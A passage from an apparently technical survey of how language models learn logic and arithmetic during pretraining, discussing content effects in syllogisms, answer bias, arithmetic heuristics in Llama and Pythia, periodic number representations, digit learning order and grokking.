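The shortcut fails if the prompt also contains an irrelevant line such as e = −a. There are then three minus signs, so a model that counts them all will answer −1, although d is still +1.

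One can also design the task so that counting never works. Rotating a triangle a third of a turn and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it first, so the model has to track the order. The model could still memorize the answers, but a table for all sequences of six such moves has 46,656 entries, while working step by step needs only a 36-entry table that the model can reuse. In informal experiments, some small transformers learned the large table anyway, while others learned to go step by step, depending on the seed and on which tokens counted towards the loss.

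### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

The evidence on surface cues in logic comes from fully trained models, so it can show which cues a model ends up using, but not when in pretraining it starts or stops using them.

One such cue is whether the conclusion is true. The argument "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid in traditional logic, which assumes that some canines exist, but a model may reject it because dogs aren't cats. Researchers call this a content effect. Lampinen and colleagues first showed it in language models in 2024, according to *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025).

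Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect with 1,280 syllogisms that cover all 64 types. Half have a true conclusion and half a false one. Without written reasoning, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 32B judged their validity with these accuracies:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
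| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The size of the effect is the average advantage that the model gets when truth and validity agree:

$$\frac{(100 - 60.9) + (98.0 - 67.5)}{2} \approx 34.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

The model was right 81.6 percent of the time overall, so it would pass an 80 percent threshold even though it rejected nearly four in ten valid arguments with false conclusions. It would score even higher on a test where the conclusion's truth usually matches the argument's validity.

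When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the effect shrank to 9.6 points. For other models, *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports effects from under 2 points in the best of 14 to 46.9 points in a weaker one.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely cause in the models' activations. They took the average difference in activations between arguments the model classified as valid and those it classified as invalid, and did the same for statements it classified as true and false. The two differences pointed in similar directions, and adding the truth difference to the activations could change whether the model classified an argument as valid. Content effects were larger in models where the two differences were more alike.

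An early checkpoint has learned few facts, so it may show little of this bias toward believable conclusions and acquire more as it learns more facts. Its accuracy on believable syllogisms could then rise without any improvement in its logical reasoning. Liu and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using nonsense syllogisms, such as ones about purple-tailed cats, although a model that rejects every absurd conclusion will still judge the invalid syllogisms correctly.

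### How GPT-2 completes a syllogism

Examining a model's internal computation can show whether it uses a general rule. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) examined how GPT-2 Medium continues "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted the model as correct if it gave C a higher probability than B.

They found a circuit that works roughly as follows:

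1. Early attention heads favour B, because the prompt has already continued "All A are" with "B".
2. Other heads detect that B occurs twice.
3. A later head uses this to lower the probability of B.
4. Further heads carry C to the end of the prompt, where it becomes the answer.

Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction, which differs from how a trained person applies a rule of inference. The circuit does more than recall particular sentences, since it works with any letters, with numbers in place of letters, and with "Each A is B". But it doesn't handle logic in general. Across 15 valid forms of syllogism, accuracy ranged from 4 to 84 percent. It was lowest for "All C are B. No A are B. Therefore, no A are C", where guessing between B and C would give 50 percent. GPT-2 almost always ranked B above C there, probably because it repeated the premise "No A are B".

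Familiar words also interfered with the model's reasoning. The circuit alone could restore the model's performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false, as in "All people are blond". The circuit was still necessary in those cases, but Kim and colleagues found signs that other heads were bringing in knowledge about the words.

Kim and colleagues also tested fully trained Pythia models. The 410-million-parameter model got 99 percent right with letters but only 40 percent with words and true premises. The 1-billion-parameter model got 30 percent with letters and 31 percent with words. If 80 percent is the threshold for having learned this syllogism, Pythia 410M would pass only when tested with letters. The researchers didn't search Pythia's checkpoints for the point at which the circuit forms, though this could be done.

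### Models that prefer one answer

Many logic tests ask for "yes" or "no", and a model may favour one answer whatever the question. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 finished models questions about words like "probably" and "might", such as whether "Savir is probably coming to the party" implies that he is certain to come. Qwen3 0.6B answered 54.8 percent of the questions correctly, mostly by answering yes. On questions without negation, it accepted 99.7 percent of the valid inferences but rejected only 3 percent of the invalid ones.

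Hasan and colleagues therefore score a model by the worse of two accuracies:

$$\text{floor} = \min(\text{accuracy when "yes" is right},\ \text{accuracy when "no" is right})$$

A model that always says yes gets 0, and one that guesses gets about 0.5. Qwen3 0.6B got 0.095. Only nine of the 29 models exceeded 0.5, and the best reached 0.675. Awkward wording explains some of the low scores, since even strong models did badly on questions that began "Does it not follow that". But only ten models exceeded 0.5 even without the negated questions. The models mostly had to answer without written reasoning, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best ones do when they reason step by step.

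The direction of the bias varies. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) found that models lean towards "yes" in propositional logic, while *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they lean towards "no" whatever the answer implied, so a tester can't correct for the bias by assuming that models agree too readily. According to *RBCorr* (2026), larger and instruction-tuned models are usually less biased than small or base ones. The pretraining checkpoints used to date a skill have had no instruction tuning, and many are small, so the bias is probably worse in them.

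Reversing the answer options can show whether a model is biased toward a word or a position. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reversed the options for statements about where things are in a picture. LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that takes both images and text, favoured the word "true", choosing it 74 percent of the time when it was option A and 98.5 percent when it was option B. The related LLaVA-NeXT 7B favoured option A, choosing it 79 percent of the time in one order and 85 percent in the other.

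### Three ways to treat "if"

When people are told "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50" and that the lawn has not been mowed, most say Paul did not get the money, although the sentence doesn't strictly rule out his earning it some other way. But when they hear "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", they often conclude that the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry.

In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) put such questions to 313 people and 25 finished models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. People gave the expected "no" to questions like the lawn one more than 88 percent of the time, and the expected "yes" to questions like the pizza one 57 percent of the time. Twelve of the models followed the truth table for "if", which leaves open what happens when the condition is false.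 Eight others, including OLMo 2 32B, treated every "if" as "if and only if". Falcon 7B tended to say yes to everything, so it got 47 percent of the pizza questions right but only 6 percent of the lawn questions.

Morosi and colleagues were asking whether models reason like people, so they marked a model down for following the truth table. In a test of logic, those answers would be the correct ones. Their results matter here because the easiest conditional questions can't tell these rules apart. Given that the ground gets wet if it rains, compare the answers to three questions:

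| Rule | It rains. Is the ground wet? | It doesn't rain. Must the ground be dry? | The ground is dry. Did it rain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth table | Yes | No | No |
| "If and only if" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always "yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The example Liu and colleagues give for their conditional task is the kind shown in the first column. A checkpoint could answer every question of this kind correctly with any of the three rules, including the one that involves no logic.

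## How models do arithmetic, and when it is more than recall

A model can also answer an arithmetic problem correctly using something narrower than a general method. It could arrive at 47 + 38 = 85 in at least four ways.

| Mechanism | How it gets 85 |
|---|---|
| Recall | The training text contained this sum, and the model stored it. |
| Partial rules | One rule favours answers from 70 to 88, another favours answers ending in 5, and others favour 85 over 75. |
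| Periodic features | The model stores each number as positions on several circles and adds the angles. |
| Digit by digit | 7 + 8 is 15, which gives 5 and a carry of 1, and 4 + 3 + 1 is 8. |

Only the last works unchanged for numbers of any length. A model can also combine them, for instance by building partial rules from periodic features.

### Recall and the frequency of numbers

If a model mostly recalls sums, it should do better on numbers that are common in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. They counted how often each number occurred and compared accuracy on the most and least frequent tenths:

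$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}_{\text{top } 10\%} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom } 10\%}$$

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9 percent of multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 points, and 88.2 percent of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. It was over 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers in the test appeared millions of times in the pretraining data.

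Part of the gap may reflect difficulty, because common numbers are often round or small, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. Frequency also hardly mattered when GPT-J converted decades to years, which it did almost perfectly after eight examples, probably because the task only requires adding a zero. Biderman and colleagues found frequency dependence in Pythia only from about halfway through training, so it is not simply an early stage that calculation later replaces.

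Later evidence is mixed. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found no clear, consistent advantage for frequent numbers in text embedding models, which turn text into vectors instead of generating more text. But the paper estimated each number's frequency from the length of its vector, a much rougher method than counting occurrences.

A model that solves new problems is not recalling their answers, but this does not show that it has a general method. A small transformer in *Too Big to Think* (2025) got a perfect score on single-digit problems it had not seen, such as 5 + 7. But on problems with inputs up to 19, it scored 0 percent in addition and 4.75 percent in subtraction.

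### The partial rules behind 226 − 68

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Meta's Llama 3 8B does arithmetic. They used problems with two numbers from 0 to 300 and kept only those that the model answered correctly. To find which components mattered, they ran the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, but replaced one component's output with its output for another problem, such as 21 + 17. They counted the component as important if this made the model less likely to give the correct answer, 158.

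They found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the end of the prompt. From the middle layers onward, neurons at that last position produce the answer. (Neurons are the units of the part of each layer that processes every position separately.)

To check this circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside it with an average over many problems. They measured the circuit's faithfulness as

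$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

where $NL$ is the model's score for the right answer divided by its highest score for any token, $c$ is the circuit alone, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component averaged out. The result was 0.96 over the four operations. This doesn't mean that the circuit got 96 percent of the answers right, because the right answer can score almost as high as the top answer and still lose. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for high faithfulness.

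Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. A rough subtraction is usually enough to find the right range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or two equal numbers. The table shows how such rules can single out 158. The first rule comes from the 150–180 neuron, and the other two are invented examples of types that the researchers found.

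| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Rules in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| 157 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 168 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| 188 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, though the figure depends on their list of types and on counting a 60 percent overlap as a match. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. The model still got many of them right because other rules supported the same answer. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to the ones it got right, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

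### The same rules during Pythia's training

Nikankin and colleagues then followed these rules through the training of Pythia 6.9B, using a checkpoint every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 (about 48 billion tokens) to step 143,000. The neurons that implement rules in the finished model took on those rules gradually, some by the first checkpoint and more at each later stage.

Some neurons implemented rules for a time and later lost them, but the neurons that kept their rules to the end contributed more, accounting on average for 79 percent of all rule neurons' contribution at a checkpoint. The rules also showed no sign of having replaced an earlier method. At every checkpoint, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero on problems the model had been solving, while switching off randomly chosen important neurons reduced it much less.

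This is the most direct evidence on how arithmetic develops in an ordinary language model, and it points to accumulation. It begins only at step 23,000, however, because the researchers found no good arithmetic performance at earlier checkpoints. A different mechanism, such as recall, could have come first. They also analysed only the problems that each checkpoint got right, and even the finished model didn't get many right:

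| Operation | Accuracy of the finished Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|
| Addition | 30% |
| Subtraction | 4% |
| Multiplication | 27% |
| Division, ignoring remainders | 75% |

The figure for division is misleading because half of the answers are 0. If acquiring an operation means reaching an absolute threshold of 80 percent accuracy, Pythia 6.9B never acquired any of the four on these numbers, although it was already using the rules within the first sixth of its training.

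### Symbols, code and words

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters use different rules for each way of writing a problem. A model that did would have to learn addition several times. The researchers wrote the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found the most important neurons for each format separately.

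The three lists overlapped most when they contained 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons were also the most widely shared. In the late layers, keeping only the shared neurons preserved most of the performance on addition and subtraction, and switching them off quickly destroyed it. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

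They conclude that failures in one format come mostly from different activations of a shared circuit. That may be too strong. These neurons produce the answer, so copying their activations from a run with the same numbers may simply copy the answer. The experiment shows that the formats share a final stage, but the model could still handle the earlier stages differently in each format. Only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, although the partial agreement was well above chance.

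In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, first in digits and then in words. They found much less circuit sharing when they spelled the numbers out.

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
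| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlap is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. An overlap of 0.145 means that two circuits of equal size share about a quarter of their neurons. Chance would give about 1 percent, because each circuit contains the top 1 percent of neurons. Models with more overlap did better on problems written in English words. When a problem in words barely engaged the circuit for digits, the answer was almost always wrong.

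The two studies are compatible, because Naganna and colleagues identified their neurons from problems that the models solved in each format, while de Varda and colleagues also included wrong answers. A model that succeeds in two formats seems to use much the same neurons for both, but it may not use those neurons when the format changes, even though it has them.

The format of a problem can affect when models start to get arithmetic right. The smallest model that Naganna and colleagues tested got 21 percent of multiplications right when they were written as symbols, 48 percent as word problems and 73 percent as code.

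### Numbers as points on circles

Rules about remainders need some representation of them. A natural one places the number $n$ on a circle with period $T$, at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

On a circle with a period of 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a point. To add 47 and 38, a model can add their angles. The number 47 is seven tenths of the way round and 38 is eight tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 85. A rough estimate of the sum then determines the tens digit. Several circles combined with a straight line for size form a helix, and researchers have found such structures in trained models.

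*Convergent Evolution* tracked the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 through the pretraining of a 300-million-parameter transformer on about 10 billion tokens. It measured the strength of the periodic pattern in the vectors that represent numbers, and how well a simple classifier could predict a number's remainder from its vector. Both measures rose smoothly.

The second measure matters more, because the periodic pattern appears even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text. The pattern was also strong in an LSTM, an older type of network, where the classifier did no better than chance. How well the classifier could read remainders depended on the training data. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 85 for last digits in the normal transformer, 29 when the numbers in each text came from other documents, and no better than chance when every number was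 a random draw with the original frequencies.

A model therefore learns something about numbers from ordinary prose before it can calculate, and this seems to help it learn addition later. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on addition, the normal model learned much faster than the one whose training data had random numbers.

Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, tested the effect more directly by adding a term to the loss that pulled the representations of numbers towards a helix. In models with 53 million parameters, this raised accuracy on unseen additions from 18 to 70 percent, averaged over training. A helix with the numbers in shuffled positions made learning worse, so the benefit did not come from the extra training signal alone. When they fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B from its checkpoint at 9 billion tokens, it reached 90 percent accuracy on two-digit addition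 about five times sooner with the helix. But the helix hurt multiplication, so a representation that helps a model learn one operation does not necessarily help with another.

Hong and colleagues also report that in OLMo 2 7B, the geometry of numbers formed long before the model could count forward from a given number. This somewhat supports the idea that models learn the order of numbers before they learn to calculate. But an ordered representation doesn't show that the model can pass a test on which of two numbers is larger.

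By the end of pretraining, models represent numbers very precisely. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) could read a number's value from its input vector almost perfectly in a range of open models. The remaining imprecision explained a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic.

Training only on addition gives less predictable results. In one experiment in *Convergent Evolution*, every number up to 999 was a single token, and the model saw about 500,000 different sums roughly 1,000 times each. With the common optimizer AdamW, accuracy on new sums rose suddenly after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens in one run, but a run with a different random seed never generalized. Similar jumps are well known in small networks trained on modular addition. With another optimizer, Muon, the periodic patterns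 had different periods.

With numbers of up to nine digits, both optimizers led smoothly to almost perfect accuracy and the usual periods. The tokenizer split these numbers into groups of three digits, so each answer token was a sum modulo 1,000:

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \text{carry}_i) \bmod 1000$$

This forces the model to learn remainders, while it can learn single-token sums in other ways. The smooth result for longer numbers also shows that harder arithmetic does not always come later or more abruptly.

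### Learning the highest digit first

Some evidence suggests that language models also process digits separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in several models, and intervening on one group selectively changed the matching digit of the answer. This structure is more orderly than a collection of rules, but the two accounts overlap, since a rule such as "the result ends in 8" concerns only the units. Having separate groups of neurons is also not the same as using the school method, which carries digits from one column to the next.

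Small transformers trained on addition in *Shattered Compositionality* did not learn in the order of the school method. Each problem had four numbers from 0 to 999, with one token per digit. Zhong, one of the study's authors, uses the example 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. A person would start on the right:

| Column | Sum of the digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
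| Units | 9 + 2 + 2 + 7 = 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 + 0 + 8 + 0 = 12 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3 + 1 + 3 + 9 = 16 | 1 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Thousands | | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

The models learned to predict the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. They kept to this order even when they wrote the answer backwards (1740 as 0471), a format that lets a model work out each carry before using it. They learned more slowly in that format. The models' errors roughly followed a bell curve around the right answer, and the curve narrowed during training.

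The likely reason is that the thousands digit is the only one that a single input digit helps to predict. Let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be the digits of the first number, and let $e_0$ to $e_3$ be the digits of the answer, both from left to right. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. For random numbers,

$$I(a_1; e_0) > 0, \qquad I(a_i; e_j) = 0 \ \text{ for } j > 0$$

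When a model adds four numbers, a first number in the 900s makes a large total more likely. But knowing that the first number ends in 9 doesn't help predict the last digit of the total, because the other three numbers can end in anything. The last digit becomes easier to predict once the model knows something about the carry. For example, if the units column contains a 9 and produces no carry, the other three digits must be 0 and the total ends in 9. The researchers propose that learning the higher digits gives the model this information about carries.

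They tested the idea by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The models then failed to learn any of the lower digits. Random answers might have disrupted training, so the researchers also kept the right answers but stopped training on the thousands digit in the reversed format. The error rate on the lower digits still stayed near 90 percent, the same as guessing. Randomizing the units digit did not prevent the model from learning the higher digits. In these runs, the models had to learn the thousands digit before they could learn the lower ones.

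The effect was weaker when the answers were in normal order and only the hundreds digit was random. The model still learned the tens and units, but it took about five times as long.

Models also learned the digits from high to low with other seeds, at sizes of up to 100 million parameters, and when Pythia 1B was fine-tuned on the same task. But in a model with a different attention pattern, the units eventually overtook the tens, and models with two other ways of encoding positions had still not learned the units after 2 million steps. When the models multiplied a long number by a single digit, they learned the product's digits from both ends. The last digit is easy to learn early because it depends on only two input digits.

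In the normal format, the models learned the tens digit after about 25,000 steps and the units digit after about 40,000. Between those points, a model could get the first three digits right and still pass an exact-match test on only about one problem in ten, by guessing the units digit. An 80 percent threshold on that test would therefore mark when the model learned the units digit, even though it could get the other digits right much earlier.

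### What the mechanisms imply for the onset of arithmetic

Each mechanism predicts a different pattern in a series of checkpoints.

| Mechanism | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Recall | Different sums have different onsets, and frequent ones come first. |
| Partial rules | Accuracy climbs gradually, at different times for different operations and number ranges. |
| Periodic features | Usable representations of numbers come before addition, and the last digit can develop separately from the size. |
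| Digit by digit with carries | Long sums follow soon after short ones. |

Language models seem to learn partial rules for arithmetic gradually, based on number features that develop earlier. This account fits the evidence better than either pure recall or the school method does. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that even finished models were less accurate with four- and six-digit numbers than with two-digit numbers, where accuracy was 97.7 to 99.6 percent. Among problems of the same length, those with longer chains of carries were not consistently harder, although they would be if errors built up from one carry to the next.

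If competence grows in this way, the onset depends heavily on the range of numbers in the test. Suppose that a checkpoint can add any two numbers from 0 to 50 and no others. It scores 100 percent on one-digit sums. On numbers from 0 to 99, it scores

$$\frac{51^2}{100^2} \approx 26\%$$

and on numbers from 0 to 300 it scores about 3 percent. The same checkpoint has either mastered addition or hardly begun.

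Even the order of two operations can depend on the test, as results for the finished GPT-J show.

| Test | Solved examples | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razeghi and colleagues, one number below 100 and one up to 50 | None | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| Razeghi and colleagues, same numbers | Two | 88.2% | 35.9% |
| Nikankin and colleagues, numbers from 0 to 300 | None | 23% | 46% |

Addition looks much easier than multiplication in the second row and harder in the third. One reason is that Nikankin and colleagues left out answers above 520, which this model splits into more than one token. The remaining multiplication problems mostly have small factors, and in about a third of them one factor is 0 or 1.

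Simple logic has far fewer cases than addition. The truth of "A and B" depends on four combinations of truth values, while there are 90,601 ways to pair two whole numbers from 0 to 300. A tester comparing the two skills can make addition appear later in training, possibly after "and" instead of before it, by allowing larger numbers.

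## Grokking and sudden transitions

Pythia accumulated its arithmetic rules gradually, but some small networks soon get every training example right, keep failing on new examples for a long time, and then improve on the new ones rather suddenly. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described and named this pattern. A sudden jump is easy to date, so it could help show whether models learn logic before arithmetic, but only if language models learn this way during pretraining and the jump marks when the skill itself appears.

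### Filling in a table of results

Power and colleagues trained small transformers on part of a table of results and tested them on the missing entries. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, so 60 + 50 is 13. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

The network trained on half of the table and got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of learning the other half until step 100,000, and needed almost a million steps to master it. At the usual batch size in these experiments, a million steps is about 100,000 passes over the same 4,656 examples.

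The length of the delay depends on the training conditions. When the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of another table, which combined rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. When the network trained on more of a table, accuracy on the training and test entries rose closer together. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step, also greatly helped the network generalize. Power and colleagues left it out of the division run to show how late generalization can come.

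Grokking occurs when models learn tables of how objects are rearranged, which is not arithmetic, and it also occurs on tasks without such tables. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and could also eliminate it from tasks like the table ones. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it even in linear regression.

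### Adding by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains exactly how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 after grokking. The model was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It places numbers on circles, as larger language models do, but in this small model researchers understand the whole calculation.

Each circle has a frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number. The network represents $a$ by the cosine and sine of its angle on the circle, $x = w_k a$, and $b$ by those of its angle, $y = w_k b$. It combines these into the cosine and sine of $x + y$, which is the angle of the sum:

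$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

It then scores every possible answer $c$ by rotating back by $c$ and adding up the results, with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each circle:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the $c$ equal to $a+b$ modulo 113 gets the highest score.

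A smaller case shows the method at work. Modulo 7, 3 + 6 is 2. On the circle with $k = 1$, each number is a seventh of a turn after the previous one, so 3 is at 154 degrees and 6 at 309. Their sum, 463 degrees, is the same direction as 103 degrees, where 2 is. With equal weights, the scores are:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
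| $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second circle widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Several circles help because, with 113 numbers, a single circle would leave the closest wrong answer at 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five. Removing any one of them from the output made the loss much higher, and removing everything except the five circles reduced it by 70 percent.

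Grokked multiplication works in a similar way, according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026). Multiplication modulo a prime can be turned into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents and gets 3⁵, which equals 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Power and colleagues noted that a network that works with arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish multiplication modulo a prime $p$ from addition modulo $p - 1$. In this setting, then, there is no reason for addition to be learned before multiplication. Ordinary text differs because it contains far more clues about what the digits mean.

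### Three stages behind one jump

In the network that adds modulo 113, test accuracy stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes over the training pairs), then rose to nearly 100 percent after about epoch 10,000. To look for earlier changes, Nanda and colleagues tracked two losses throughout training. The first was the loss when they kept only the five final circles in the network's output. The second was the loss on the training pairs when they removed those circles. If removing the circles raises the second loss, the network is using rotation on the training pairs and not just memory. They found three stages.

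| Epochs | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorization | The network fits the training pairs without using the five circles. |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | It increasingly uses rotation for the training pairs, but the test loss stays high. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Weight decay removes the memorized answers, and the test loss suddenly drops. |

An accuracy threshold would suggest that the network learned addition at about epoch 10,000, but by then the mechanism had been forming for more than 8,000 epochs. During most of that time, the memorized answers probably outweighed the rotation on new pairs. The measurements require knowing which circles the finished network uses, so researchers can use them to explain a jump afterwards but not to predict it.

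These networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and the training and test losses fell sharply together, so a sudden improvement can occur without grokking.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks have learned qualitatively different ways of doing modular addition, depending on their training settings.

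### Chaining and comparing facts

Transformers can also grok relational tasks. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers from scratch on invented facts and tested whether the models could combine two facts without writing out any steps.

In the chaining task, the model might learn that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, and then have to give the birth year of Barack's wife. The data covered 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and training included every individual fact and many of the combinations. The model fitted the training data within about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new combinations had never exceeded 9.2 percent. It approached perfect accuracy on them only after about 50 times as many steps.

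But Wang and colleagues also set aside 5 percent of the facts, which the model learned individually but was never trained to combine. It failed to chain these facts even after 2 million training steps. In the comparison task, which involved judgments such as which of two people is younger, the model generalized both to new pairs and to entities whose facts it had only learned individually.

The difference comes from where the model stores facts. To chain two facts, the model looks up the first in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so it needs a second copy of any fact used in the second step. Storing that copy doesn't reduce the training loss if the fact never appears in a chained training example. To compare two entities, the model looks up a fact about each in parallel in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough.

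Wang and colleagues explain the timing with an idea from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), in which a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one. If there are $N$ single facts and $\phi N$ combinations in the training data, the number of facts each circuit has to store is roughly

$$N_{\text{memorizing}} = (1+\phi)N, \qquad N_{\text{generalizing}} \leq 2N$$

In the run described above, $\phi$ was 7.2, so memorizing required storing 8.2$N$ facts, while generalizing required storing at most 2$N$. Weight decay favours the circuit that needs less storage, and this effect strengthens as $\phi$ rises. When $\phi$ was 18, the model reached 96.7 percent accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data, so generalization was hardly delayed. Adding data at the same $\phi$ did not speed up generalization relative to fitting.

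Accuracy on the ordinary new combinations climbed from 9 percent to nearly 100, but the model still could not chain some of the facts it knew. Testing only those combinations would have missed this limit, so a dramatic jump in accuracy doesn't guarantee a general skill. The experiments also show that a model can generalize very differently on two relational tasks that look equally simple. They contained no arithmetic, so they don't show whether models learn relations before or after it.

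### Can a model grok text it sees once?

Grokking requires a training set that the network can fit while still failing on unseen examples. In pretraining, the model sees most text about once, so the training loss mostly measures how well it predicts unseen text. A large gap between performance on seen and unseen examples is therefore unlikely to develop.

Short, common sums such as "2 + 2 = 4" may be an exception. They appear often in web text, so a model could memorize the most frequent ones first and find a more general method later. Nikankin and colleagues saw no sign of this shift in Pythia, but they could not analyse the earliest checkpoints.

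Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) argue in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that pretraining involves a local form of grokking, in which the model groks different kinds of text at different times. They examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter relative of the OLMo models. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer sends each token to only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts.

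They call a piece of training text memorized from step $t^*$ if its loss $\ell$ is low from then on and stays close to its value at the final checkpoint $T$:

$$\ell(t) \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad |\ell(t) - \ell(T)| \leq \delta \quad \text{for all } t \geq t^*$$

In each of four subject areas, accuracy on a related benchmark began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized a certain amount of text. This threshold was far higher for mathematics and code than for commonsense questions or chemistry. The result is weak evidence that models learn mathematics late, and even weaker evidence that they learn logic before arithmetic.

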